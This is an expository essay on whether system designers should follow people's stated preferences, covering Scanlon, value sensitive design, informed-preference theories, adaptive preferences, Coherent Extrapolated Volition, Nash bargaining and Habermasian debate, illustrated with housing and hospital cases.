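In his best-known example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. That doesn't make the man's claim on others for help with the monument as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat. Suppose a charity asked him to rate his wants, and he gave the monument 10 and food 7. If the charity went by the strength of his preferences, it would help with the monument before it helped with food. Measuring how much people want something by the risks they take for it, as Harsanyi suggests, would favor the monument even more, because the man is risking his health to build it.

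Scanlon's example concerns what other people owe the man, not whether he is wrong about his own good. The monument may matter more to his life than his dinner. One can therefore accept Harsanyi's principle that a person's own preferences determine what is good for that person, and still deny that a stronger want makes a stronger claim. In the housing queue, one applicant may long for a flat with a view and rate it 9 out of 10. Another has asthma and lives in a mouldy room, but has stopped expecting much and rates the same flat 5. Most housing officers would put the second applicant first, even if they believed both ratings.

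Scanlon thought that we seem to use an objective standard, but he was not sure that he could justify it, because the reasons for using one are inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, an officer who puts asthma before the view may say that health is more urgent and, when asked why, that it has a stronger claim on public help. So Scanlon gives critics of stated preferences a convincing case against measuring claims by the strength of wants, but no secure replacement.

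### When acceptance becomes the measure of success

Designers seldom argue explicitly that whatever clients want is right, but they can reach much the same position by treating a system as successful if the client accepts it. The Swedish information-systems researcher Kristo Ivanov described this in *Commented selections on presuppositions of participatory cooperative argumentative design and change* (1993). His early research had helped prepare the way for participatory development, and he had tried to work out how designers, managers, clients, users and other affected people should relate to one another as a system is continuously redesigned. He complained that when others applied such ideas, they first dropped the refinements that distinguished the ideas from ordinary market orientation. Success came to mean "clients' acceptance, equated to managerial acceptance".

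First the client's acceptance of the system replaces the question of whether it is any good, and then the manager's acceptance replaces the client's. Ivanov also complained that his colleagues had reduced ethics to making conflicts of interest explicit and possibly negotiating over them. He was writing from experience and does not count the projects in which this happened. His answer drew heavily on Christian thought, which many designers will not share. The mechanism is still plausible, because the party that accepts the system is usually the one that pays for it.

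Some theories of design have the same problem. Ivanov's seminar notes, *Ethics and Politics in Design and System Cultures* (2001), summarise one in which a design's value depends on how well it meets the client's desires and the designer's intentions. It also holds that some desires are bad and that designers answer to future generations as well. Anyone who accepts both views needs a second standard to identify the bad desires. Its proposed safeguard is the designer's character, which leaves the client and everyone else dependent on the designer's own values.

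Ivanov drew mainly on the American systems philosopher C. West Churchman. Ivanov's *Dialectical Systems Design and Beyond* (2000) sets out the twelve categories Churchman gave planners to consider. They begin with clients, purposes and measures of performance, and also include the environment, the guarantor (roughly, whatever gives people grounds to trust that a plan will turn out well) and the "enemies of the systems approach". A planner who knew only what the clients wanted would still have to work out most of these categories.

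Werner Ulrich, whom Ivanov calls Churchman's most serious active student, developed critical systems heuristics, the set of boundary questions that each have an "is" and an "ought" form. An analyst who has to write down both who the client is and who the client ought to be cannot substitute one answer for the other unnoticed. The questions don't supply the "ought" answer, but they make it harder to omit.

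### What value sensitive design leaves open

Value sensitive design is the best-known method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Its practitioners consult both the people who will use a system and those it will affect indirectly. They define a value broadly, as what people "consider important in life" (quoted in Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021, *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*). An early project, from 2000 to 2002, dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers developed a model of informed consent and used it first to criticise existing systems and then to guide new designs. Informed consent served as a standard by which they could fault software even though people were already using it.

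In *What Values in Design?*, Manders-Huits (2010) treated value sensitive design as the prime candidate for building moral values into technology, but faulted it for lacking an ethical foundation. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, take up the criticism that without a commitment to some ethical theory, designers cannot tell genuine moral values from "mere stakeholders-preferences" and have no principle to limit which values they attend to. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap* records the further criticism that the method cannot justify prioritizing one value over another when they conflict.

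Suppose the housing office consults people who live near its flats, and they say they value the character of the area. When a researcher asks what they mean, they explain that they don't want families on benefits in their street. The applicants say they value fairness. Both groups have named something they consider important in life, so a designer with only the broad definition might try to accommodate both, perhaps by steering families on benefits to other streets. He would have no reason to leave the neighbours' wish off the list of values, and no basis for deciding how much weight to give each value if he included it. He also couldn't explain why the list should leave out other things residents care about, such as parking or dogs.

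Defenders of the method can point out that its founders were especially concerned with moral values such as fairness, justice and human welfare. That focus would help exclude the neighbours' wish, but it would not settle every case, because the neighbours might argue it is only fair for long-standing residents to have a say in who moves in.

Friedman and colleagues include the ethical underpinnings of the method as an open question in their list of challenges, which came out of a workshop of 41 researchers in Leiden. They admit that work in this tradition has not directly addressed power, and that many projects assumed the research team's practices, organisational policies or the law would support "doing the right thing". They also suggest several ways to evaluate the method, such as showing that it yields designs that support moral values in many fields, or that stakeholders find its results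 more acceptable than those of ordinary design. The plan to steer families to other streets might fail the first test but pass the second, if the applicants were glad of any flat at all.

They also note that projects have drawn on diverse ethical frameworks. This could be a strength, since a hospital and a water company may need different ones. But each team would still have to choose a framework and defend it, which is close to what the critics want. *What is Design for Values?* explicitly distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability. Delft Design for Values aims at both, so its designers examine whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable before relying on them.

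### "Whose ethics?"

If a designer may exclude the neighbours' wish from the list, the designer's values seem to have replaced theirs. People who ask "Whose ethics?" suspect that "ethical justification" is a respectable name for the preferences of whoever is in charge. They have reason to worry, because experts have often been confident and wrong about how other people should live.

But declining to discuss ethics does not make a system neutral, because somebody has still decided that wants should prevail, and whose wants. Tribe observed that when the parties to a dispute use policy analysis as a weapon, it consistently serves only the values of people who are motivated and able to get an analyst's help. Such analysis tends to leave out values that many people hold weakly, as well as the interests of future generations. In the housing office, leaving ethics aside is likely to produce rule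 A, because the managers commissioned the program.

A stated want also gives other people less to examine than a reason does. If a manager says "I want rule A", the applicants can check whether he is sincere, but not much else. If an official says that families in danger should come first, the applicants can ask whether the office measures danger fairly and whether the same reason would cover a single man in danger. A reason can be good no matter who proposes it, and the designer's own reasons must be open to the same questions. Klein and Hirschheim derive a check from Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they would accept as general laws. The check requires that analysts not object to using, in their own work, the type of system they design for others. A team whose system takes the variety out of other people's jobs should be willing to have its own jobs changed in the same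 way. The check is imperfect, since an analyst who likes repetitive work would pass it too easily, but it does put the burden on the designer.

A designer does not need to settle which moral theory is true. Jacobs and Huldtgren argue for a mid-level ethical theory, one more specific than a general account of right and wrong but broader than a judgement about a single case. Medical ethics has worked this way for decades. Doctors who disagree about the foundations of morality can usually agree that they should respect patients' choices, avoid harm, do good and treat people justly. But these principles can conflict, and they include no rule for weighing one against another.

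Scanlon's later theory, which judges actions by principles that no one could reasonably reject, suggests how much agreement a designer could hope for. More than one set of principles might pass that test. Adams (2001) notes that some types of action would be ruled out by every set that passes, though he leaves open whether there would be enough of them. Suppose three sets pass for housing: one puts need first, one puts waiting time first and one uses a lottery among everyone eligible. All three forbid officials to sell places on the list or to exclude Amina because of her religion, but they differ on whether she or Brian should get the flat.

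A decision-support system would apply this kind of justification as a filter before scoring. It would remove options that every defensible set of principles forbids, then rank the others by people's stated weights. The filter would probably exclude the neighbours' wish to keep out families on benefits, but it would still allow disagreement about how much speed matters compared with waiting time.

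Tribe describes how analysts can handle claims that are too serious to trade away casually but not clearly absolute. They can treat such a claim as a constraint and calculate the cost of respecting it. Analysts of the Delaware estuary put dollar values on better swimming, fishing and boating. They could equally have taken the water quality that someone thought we owe to future generations and calculated the cost of achieving it. The housing program could keep the 14-day period for tenants' appeals fixed and show the managers what it costs in lost rent. If the managers thought the cost too high, they would have to say so openly and give reasons that a tenant facing eviction could answer.

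## Preferences corrected by information and reflection

A filter removes options that nobody could defend to the people they harm, but the program then ranks the rest by weights that may be based on mistakes. The nurse, for example, set her fifteen-minute limit before she had heard of the night bus. Philosophers who defend informed-preference theories would correct such mistakes before ranking the options, because they hold that what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them.

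Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sorts preferences by how much they have been corrected. Actual preferences are those people have when they choose. Informed preferences are those they can form with accurate information and careful judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Fumagalli defends informed preferences as a standard and considers ideal ones an untenable extreme. Informed preferences must also be reasonably consistent. Someone choosing a flat who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will always wish she had taken a different one.

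### From Brandt's therapy to Railton's adviser

The least controversial corrections concern the means to a person's goals. The philosopher Donald Hubin imagines a friend who wants only to make as much money as possible on the stock market and asks him for advice. She thinks Megamotors is a good investment, but he knows the shares will crash. It would be perverse to tell her to buy them because she thinks they will do well. Telling the nurse about the night bus is the same kind of advice, since it doesn't change her goal of reaching her shifts.

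Richard Brandt wanted to correct people's aims as well. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he defined a good thing as one that a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient uses the science of his day, publicly available evidence and the principles of logic to identify every fact that could affect his desires, then pictures each one vividly and repeatedly. Brandt considered the desires that survive this process rational. He called the reflection value-free because it relies only on facts and logic, and nobody tells the patient what he ought to want.

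A man might refuse flats in any building that allows dogs because one bit him when he was four. If his aversion faded after he repeatedly pictured how rarely dogs bite, Brandt would call it irrational. A dislike of barking would probably survive. Brandt's therapy therefore removes desires that depend on false beliefs or on accidents of upbringing. But Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a review of this literature, reports the philosopher Don Loeb's objection that the science of the day can be wrong or incomplete. A smoker in 1920 could have faced all the science of his time and still wanted cigarettes, and by Brandt's definition they would have been good for him.

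Full information also changes what a person needs. If the nurse knew everything about every flat, she would not want to pay for a survey, but the actual nurse may badly need one. Philosophers call it the conditional fallacy when a theory overlooks the side effects of the change it asks people to imagine. Peter Railton tried to avoid it by making the informed self an adviser. In a passage from 1986 quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he takes an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own psychology and circumstances. This turns A into A+. Railton then asks A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position. In short:

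X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X, were A+ in A's circumstances.

The nurse's adviser would want her to want a survey. Railton's test removes errors about facts and means, along with wishes that make sense only for somebody who already knows everything. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, writes that Railton takes natural facts to determine a person's "objective interests", whatever anyone thinks of them. But the adviser still starts from the person's own psychology. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains that Railton did not want an account of a person's good to be "intolerably alienating", as it might be if nothing in her could ever respond to it.

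### Adaptive preferences

People also stop wanting things because they can't have them. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the political theorist Jon Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the test of justice if wants adjust to whatever is available. If only the fox's wants counted, keeping the grapes out of reach would do it no harm. Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from learning, as when someone tries grapes and dislikes them, and from deliberate self-discipline, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less. Adaptation happens without the person noticing, and it tends to reverse when the option becomes available.

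The economist Amartya Sen applied this point to lasting poverty, where people may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems realistic. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but hardly any widows did, although Sen considered widows especially deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in the Mahbubnagar area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they had not protested and apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

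People can also keep quiet about wants they still have. A woman may not complain because she thinks complaining is useless or dangerous. A housing applicant may tick "any flat" because she fears losing her place if she looks choosy. She would probably state her wants if the office guaranteed her place, but the guarantee would make no difference if she had really stopped hoping for a dry room. A designer usually can't tell from a form whether an applicant is afraid to ask or has stopped hoping, so he should be cautious about claiming to know what she really wants.

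### Limits on means and limits on knowledge

Elster's fox helps to explain why Ackoff's idealised design can work. People who may suppose that the grapes are within reach have less reason to call them sour. Ackoff lifts limits on means, while informed-preference theorists lift limits on knowledge and leave people's options as they are. Take the applicant with asthma who lives in a mouldy room. Her answers might go like this:

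| What the interviewer changes | What she might ask for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An electric heater |
| She may suppose that cost and supply do not matter | A bigger room with two heaters |
| She learns that mould is probably causing her attacks | Treatment for the mould |
| Both | A dry flat with good ventilation |

When she can have anything but has learned nothing new, she asks for more of what she already thinks would help. She asks for a repair if she learns about the mould but expects to stay where she is. Using both methods therefore seems better than using either alone.

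Yet after years of refusals, she might still ask for the bigger room even if she knew about the mould and could have anything, because neither would necessarily change her view of what she is entitled to. She can know the medical facts without believing that anybody owes her a dry home. The women in Nussbaum's example may have changed partly because they came to see clean water as something they could claim, which is a judgement about justice as well as a piece of information. Sen and Nussbaum therefore assess how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or moving about freely, as well as by what they want.

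Ackoff's participants state their own wishes, but a designer has to estimate what A+ would advise because nobody can interview him.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for making such estimates is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which suggests that a future superintelligent system should predict what humankind would want under better conditions, and act on that. In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and says that giving Fred box A would not really help him.

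The system would work out what people would want under several conditions, each of which removes something from their actual wishes:

- If they knew more, they would drop wishes that rest on false beliefs, such as Fred's wish for box A.
- If they thought faster, they would drop clumsy plans. Someone who wants to fetch a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
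- If they were more the people they wished they were, they would drop urges that they themselves reject. Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but he really hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if the hatred faded he would be horrified at what he had wanted.
- If they had "grown up farther together", they would drop views that they hold only because they have not yet lived and argued with other people for long enough.

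Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard it explained. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. The system would also track contradictions in what people want and uncertainty about what they would come to want.

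Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, and if the predictions became too chaotic, the system would have to stop rather than guess. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reconsidered building in the rules on agreement, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He wanted a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or switch off.

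Yudkowsky was much more cautious about people helping one another. He wrote that a helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". This seems the better rule for a letting site too. Yudkowsky also denied that even the superintelligent system's conclusions would have moral authority, or that anyone who disagreed with them would have to change their mind.

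Learning can create wants as well as correct them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up empty. (The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.) If the hunter learned enough to care about this question too, it would be odd to say that he had wanted to know the answer all along. Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, himself wondered whether a person would recognise the later selves it extrapolates. Measuring how far those selves are from the present one shows how serious the problem is, but doesn't solve it.

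### Whether one adviser can compare different lives

To advise a person, A, the fully informed version of that person, A+, must know what each of A's possible lives would be like from the inside. Sobel argued in 1994 that it is hard to see how anyone could know this. In one of his examples, A+ lives the lives one after another and soon has had many first kisses, so the next cannot feel as it would to someone who has never kissed anybody.

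He might instead forget each life before starting the next, but the judgements he forms in different lives may conflict. Suppose the nurse could stay near her father or become a ship's nurse. After years at home she might find life at sea lonely and pointless, and after years at sea she might find life at home unbearably limited. An adviser who remembered both judgements would still need a way to weigh them.

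In a passage Fumagalli quotes, the philosopher Connie Rosati argues that the fully informed person may not be someone whose judgements the actual person "would recognize as authoritative". The nurse could reasonably ask why she should defer to somebody who has lived many different lives and may have little in common with her. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. More information about marriage will not give her a stable standard, because she already knows how each choice would turn out.

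*Against utilitarianism* suggests dropping the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake. One reader's comment there compares Alice, who spends her day with a good book, and Bob, who spends his under attack by angry baboons. Alice clearly has the better day, and we can see this without perfect knowledge of both. Another reader suggests that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable.

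These replies work well for decision support, where users are usually choosing something smaller than a whole life. The site can show the nurse that one flat is noisy and another is far from her father, and leave them unranked if her own informed judgement wavers between them. The objections are stronger against ideal preferences, which require complete information, than against the informed preferences that Fumagalli defends.

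### Why correct preferences at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questioned whether people who think a person's wants determine her good have any reason to correct those wants. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to replace a weak watch battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and a weak battery would not matter. Similarly, if the nurse's wants make things good for her, it is unclear why her uninformed wants should not do so. If information makes her wants more accurate, there must be something for them to be accurate about, and then they only track her good rather than determine it. Enoch allowed that his argument is weaker against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary understanding of value.

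Sobel replied with the example of a careful ice cream tester, who cleans his palate between flavours, tastes them all when equally hungry and varies their order. These precautions let him find out what each flavour is like, and then his own liking decides. They don't assume that one flavour is really the best. On this view, a desire formed in ignorance is not fully a desire for the thing itself. If the nurse asks for the flat over the bar because she imagines it is quiet, she wants the quiet flat she has imagined.

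Sobel had been one of the main critics of full-information theories, but he still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems convincing for corrections that give a person a truer picture of her options. It is less helpful for a condition such as Yudkowsky's "more the people we wished we were". Removing Fred's hatred favours some of his desires over others, because he would rather be without the hatred, but it doesn't show him more clearly what killing Steve would be like. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people can be wrong about how to get what they value, and can choose which hypothetical selves to treat as authorities. But it advises against treating idealised values as a fixed truth that people only have to discover.

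### The well-informed person who still wants something cruel

Suppose the neighbour who wants to keep Amina out goes through Brandt's therapy, learning all about her and vividly picturing what another winter in a hostel would do to her. He may change his mind, since a lot of prejudice rests on false beliefs. But he may also want her kept out just as much, or enjoy the thought of her going through that winter.

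Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences, which suggests that he did not expect knowledge and sound reasoning to remove them by themselves. In words that Fumagalli quotes, the exclusion covered "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that a person who bears ill will towards others still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of that person's personality has no claim to be considered.

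Some philosophers object that such exclusions confuse what is good for a person with what is morally good. The neighbour might be better off, in his own terms, if Amina stayed away. One can accept this and still disregard his malice when deciding what a housing office should do.

Brandt hoped that people who had been through his therapy would support a utilitarian moral code, which aims at everybody's welfare. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that they would choose it mainly because they were already benevolent. The chapter also argues that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. If that is right, the bigoted desires of a calm, well-adjusted person could pass the test.

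Railton can reply that A+ was only meant to identify A's non-moral good. To decide what is morally right, Railton counts everyone's interests equally, so the neighbour's wish must be weighed against Amina's much greater interest in having a home. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the rule that everyone counts equally, which is a moral premise that no amount of information about flats or neighbours would supply.

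Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to care about fairness, and the other 80 per cent might let anyone who owned enough computing power create and torture innocent, feeling beings. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights into the system. He argued that programmers who did so would be imposing their own views on humanity, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off if necessary. He also said he would decline to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them. A judge who rejects the outcome because it is cruel must be applying some standard other than what the extrapolated majority wants.

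Correcting what people know therefore adds no moral standard to their preferences, and neither does idealised design, which removes limits on what they can have. Someone has to add that standard separately, by excluding malice, counting people equally or appointing a judge.

Even requiring that preferences be informed involves choices about values. Somebody must decide which facts are relevant and how vividly to present them. If the letting site shows the nurse how lonely her father is before it shows her the rent, she may give a different answer. Fumagalli notes that the economists McQuillin and Sugden call the concepts of complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative".

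### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the idea that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes her better off. People do not always aim at their own benefit, and even when they do, false beliefs may lead them to prefer what is worse for them. A housing applicant who gives her place in the queue to her sister gets what she wants but waits longer for a home. A nurse who chooses a flat over a bar because she wrongly believes it is quiet gets the flat she asked for, but has to live with the noise.

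On their view, preferences are still reliable evidence of welfare if people "seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of what is good for them". A designer would therefore need to check that the person is choosing for her own benefit, knows the relevant facts and is competent to judge them. The less these conditions hold, the less her stated preference shows about her welfare. The widows near Calcutta who reported no health problems gave weak evidence that they were well, and a doctor's examination would have been a better guide.

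Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, rejects defining welfare by preferences but largely defends the way economists use preferences to explain and predict what people do. His position fits Enoch's example of the watch, since correcting a preference makes sense if the preference is an instrument for learning about something else. The disadvantage is that someone eventually has to say, at least roughly, what welfare is in order to know what the preferences are evidence of. That may be manageable in ordinary cases. Without a theory of welfare, the designers of a letting site can still know that most people are better off if they can sleep, just as people could recognize a fever long before they had a theory of heat.

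Fumagalli would disagree with Hausman about what makes the nurse better off, but both could support telling her about the noise and asking her again. Their conclusions would differ if she understood the facts, thought carefully about her own comfort and still chose the flat above the bar. Fumagalli would then count getting the flat she prefers as part of what makes her better off, while Hausman could say that she had probably chosen well but might still be wrong. Neither view alone would justify overruling her. If she chose the flat because it was two streets from her father, her choice would be poor evidence about her own welfare, but the site still should not move the flat down her list.

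## Negotiation and reasoned debate as a way from goals to ethics

Well-informed people can still want incompatible things, and a designer cannot determine who should give way by correcting their preferences. One proposal is for the parties to state their goals, explain the interests behind them, and settle any remaining conflict on terms they can all accept. The designer does not have to supply a moral standard, because the parties are supposed to arrive at one together.

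Asking about interests sometimes removes the conflict. Suppose a hospital's programmers have 100 hours a month to share between the billing department and the maternity ward. Billing asks for 80 hours and the ward asks for 60. When the programmers ask why, they learn that billing wants to catch errors in invoices and the ward wants to catch errors in drug records. Each request includes 40 hours for matching patients' names across the same two databases. The programmers need to do that only once, so they can do everything both departments asked for in 100 hours.

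Usually some conflict remains. The parties can then bargain, accepting or refusing offers based on what they could get without a deal, or they can argue about whose claim has better reasons. Either method may lead to an agreement, but the two would probably lead to different agreements.

### How a bargain divides 100 hours

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should each expect from a deal if they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He set the value of no deal at zero for each of them and required the result to meet three conditions:

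- No other available deal would be better for both of them.
- If their situations are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Taking away deals that they would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.

Nash measured each person's gains on that person's own scale, so doubling all of one person's numbers makes no difference. He proved that the only rule that fits these requirements is to choose the deal with the highest product of the two gains. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and gets things worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gains 5 by his own measure, so the product is 60. If Bill also gave Jack a box, which is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack, their gains would be 8 and 6 and the product would fall to 48.

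The same rule can divide the programmers' time. Suppose that next month the two departments have no work in common and each could use all 100 hours. If talks fail, an old agreement guarantees billing 40 hours, the ward gets nothing, and the hospital director gives the other 60 hours to somebody else. If billing gets x hours, it gains x − 40 and the ward gains 100 − x, so the departments should maximise

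(x − 40)(100 − x)

The product is 900 when x is 70, and it falls to 875 when x is 65 or 75. Billing therefore gets 70 hours and the ward gets 30. In general, if b and w are the hours that billing and the ward would have without a deal, billing's share is 50 + (b − w)/2. Each extra hour in billing's fallback adds half an hour to its share.

| Billing's fallback | Ward's fallback | Billing gets | Ward gets |
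|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

This result does not depend entirely on Nash's conditions. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different rule from a different set of conditions, and that rule also gives 70 and 30 here.

This split is arguably fair if the starting point was fair, since each department ends up 30 hours better off than it would be without a deal. But if billing has its guarantee because the director used to run billing, the bargain carries that favouritism into the new split.

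Urgency has little effect. If every hour were worth ten times as much to the ward, the product would be ten times as large for every division and would still peak at 70. Need can even count against the party that has it. Suppose the ward's first hours matter most, because they cover the checks that protect newborn babies from wrong doses, and its benefit grows with the square root of its hours. The departments would then maximise (x − 40)√(100 − x), which peaks at 80. The ward would get only 20 hours instead of 30, because leaving with nothing would hurt it more. Housing applicants with nowhere else to live would be in a similar position.

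Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other without the other's consent, so the only threat in his model is to walk away. Real departments can do worse; billing, for example, might hold up the ward's purchase orders until the ward gives in. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) lets the final division depend on a threat point as well as the status quo, and drops the condition that parties in interchangeable situations gain equally. The result is a class of possible solutions rather than one.

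The ward may well accept 30 hours, since 30 is better than nothing. Its acceptance shows that it had no better option, but not that it thinks the division is justified.

### Debate in which only reasons count

Klein and Hirschheim wanted the parties to agree for reasons that would persuade them regardless of what each could fall back on without an agreement. In the 1996 text, published in 2001 as *Choosing between competing design ideals in information systems development*, the parties argue about a design ideal, the value that gives a system its purpose and is meant to justify it.

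Kant's rules of skill and prudence cannot supply such reasons, because they apply only where nobody disputes the ends. Klein and Hirschheim count most advice on running a successful project as prudence, and note that opponents of a new system can get similar advice. Bargaining tips also help either side, so they cannot help the hospital decide whether invoices or drug records should come first. The hospital needs a moral rule to decide that, and Klein and Hirschheim think people can arrive at one through reasoning.

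They took their model of reasoning from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who called it rational discourse. By their account, it has four conditions:

- Everyone has an equal chance to start a debate at any time, and to continue it with speeches, rebuttals, questions and answers.
- Everyone has an equal chance to interpret, assert, recommend, explain and justify, and to challenge others when they do so. In the long run, no assumption escapes criticism.
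- Everyone is equally able to express attitudes, feelings and intentions. This guards against insincerity and self-deception.
- Everyone is equally able to give and refuse orders, to make promises and ask for them, and to call others to account. Without this, people would have an equal chance to speak only on paper.

Together these conditions define what Habermas called the ideal speech situation. In the hospital, billing would have to defend its guarantee of 40 hours instead of simply benefiting from it. A midwife could ask why billing has the guarantee. If billing had once paid for a programmer out of its own budget, she might consider that a good reason, but she would be less persuaded if the reason were that the director used to work in billing.

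The participants also check each argument in four ways. If the billing manager says that her project will save the hospital £200,000 and that savings should come first, the others can ask whether they understand what she means by savings, whether the figure is true, whether she believes it, and whether the priority she gives to savings fits norms that have already stood up to debate. An inflated figure breaks the rules of rational discourse, though it may be a good opening move in a bargain.

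Participants in the debate first identify the possible design ideals, then gather information about what each would lead to, and finally build arguments for the one with the best support. If they still disagree, they vote.

### Power, time and language

Few hospitals hold debates like this. Klein and Hirschheim describe three barriers to them in organisations:

- **Social barriers** come from inequalities of power, education and resources, which bias what people notice and what they pass on.
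- **Economic and motivational barriers** arise because debate takes time and most people don't want to spend hours answering every objection. Many workplaces also discourage open disagreement.
- **Linguistic barriers** arise because words are ambiguous, complicated matters are hard to express and nobody can absorb very long reports.

To overcome these barriers, they want organisations to borrow checks and balances from courts and parliaments. They suggest fixed turns for speakers, debates between directly opposed positions, and advice from informed outsiders. They also recommend meeting software that keeps comments anonymous, so that a junior employee can contradict her boss.

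Anonymity helps with the social barrier but makes some of Habermas's conditions harder to meet. If nobody knows who wrote a comment, nobody can ask the writer to account for it, and it is harder to tell whether the writer is sincere. Klein and Hirschheim admit that the designers of such software had not worked out how to keep illegitimate power out of the discussion, so they propose an ombudsman to oversee it. This is sensible, but an ombudsman appointed by the hospital's director may find the director, who has the most power, the hardest person to control.

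Enid Mumford, a British researcher, developed one of the best-known methods for holding such discussions at work, called ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer Systems). *Generating Real Business Value* (Bednar and Welch, 2008) describes how groups of employees discuss their job satisfaction and the technical requirements of their work in a series of steps, then redesign the work and the system together. A facilitator helps them choose a method, settle conflicts and remember important factors, but must never decide for them or push them towards a particular choice.

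ETHICS builds on socio-technical design, an approach from the Tavistock Institute in London whose founders wanted to make work more humane and workplaces more democratic. Mumford worried that designers who set a system's objectives in purely technical terms would find out too late how it affected people's jobs. Bednar and Welch give two examples of companies that went wrong by leaving users out. One installed a business system with some functions that none of the intended users would use, and eventually provided an alternative for those tasks. Another celebrated finishing a project on time and within budget, until its auditors pointed out that hardly anybody was using what it had produced. These cases support involving users, but they don't show that users who take part reach a fairer result.

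Critics considered ETHICS too elaborate and slow. The designers of a later method, Multiview, cut back the parts that took the most time. Bednar and Welch think this was a mistake, because people need that time to learn and to think creatively. Their own worry about participation is that groups can turn on members who do not conform and that some people manipulate discussions to get what they want. They also argue that employees who are only consulted, or who send a representative, do not control the design.

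Despite its name, the method settles only some ethical questions. Employees know a lot about what makes their work satisfying, and their employer cares about productivity, so a design that improves both is good for the participants. But midwives and billing clerks could agree on a system that suits them and leaves patients waiting longer on the telephone.

### How to criticise a value

When a debate reaches a disagreement about values, many people assume that argument has to stop. The philosopher Hans Albert thought that people can criticise values much as scientists criticise theories, by looking for something that counts against them. Klein and Hirschheim adopt four of what he called bridge principles:

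1. **Ought implies can.** People can reject a value that demands the impossible. They should be careful not to mistake a social convention for a law of human nature.
2. **Congruence with established knowledge.** If the only defence of a rule clashes with what people have good reason to believe, that counts against the rule. One example is the defence of slavery as God's will, which Klein and Hirschheim attribute to St Augustine. They also use this principle to check a design ideal against the values of the wider society.
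3. **New experiences.** People should reconsider a value if following it has bad consequences that they did not foresee, or if new evidence shows that it probably will.
4. **New moral ideas.** A new theory can expose a weakness in an old one, as the philosopher John Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism did.

Klein and Hirschheim apply these principles to the ideal of participatory design, in which a system's future users help to design it. They set out the argument in a form devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. It begins with facts, such as how many users are unhappy with their systems and why. The claim is that organisations ought to adopt participatory design. A general reason, that democratic choice is superior, connects the facts to the claim. Historical evidence and philosophical arguments about democratic and authoritarian societies support that reason. The form also leaves room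 for objections.

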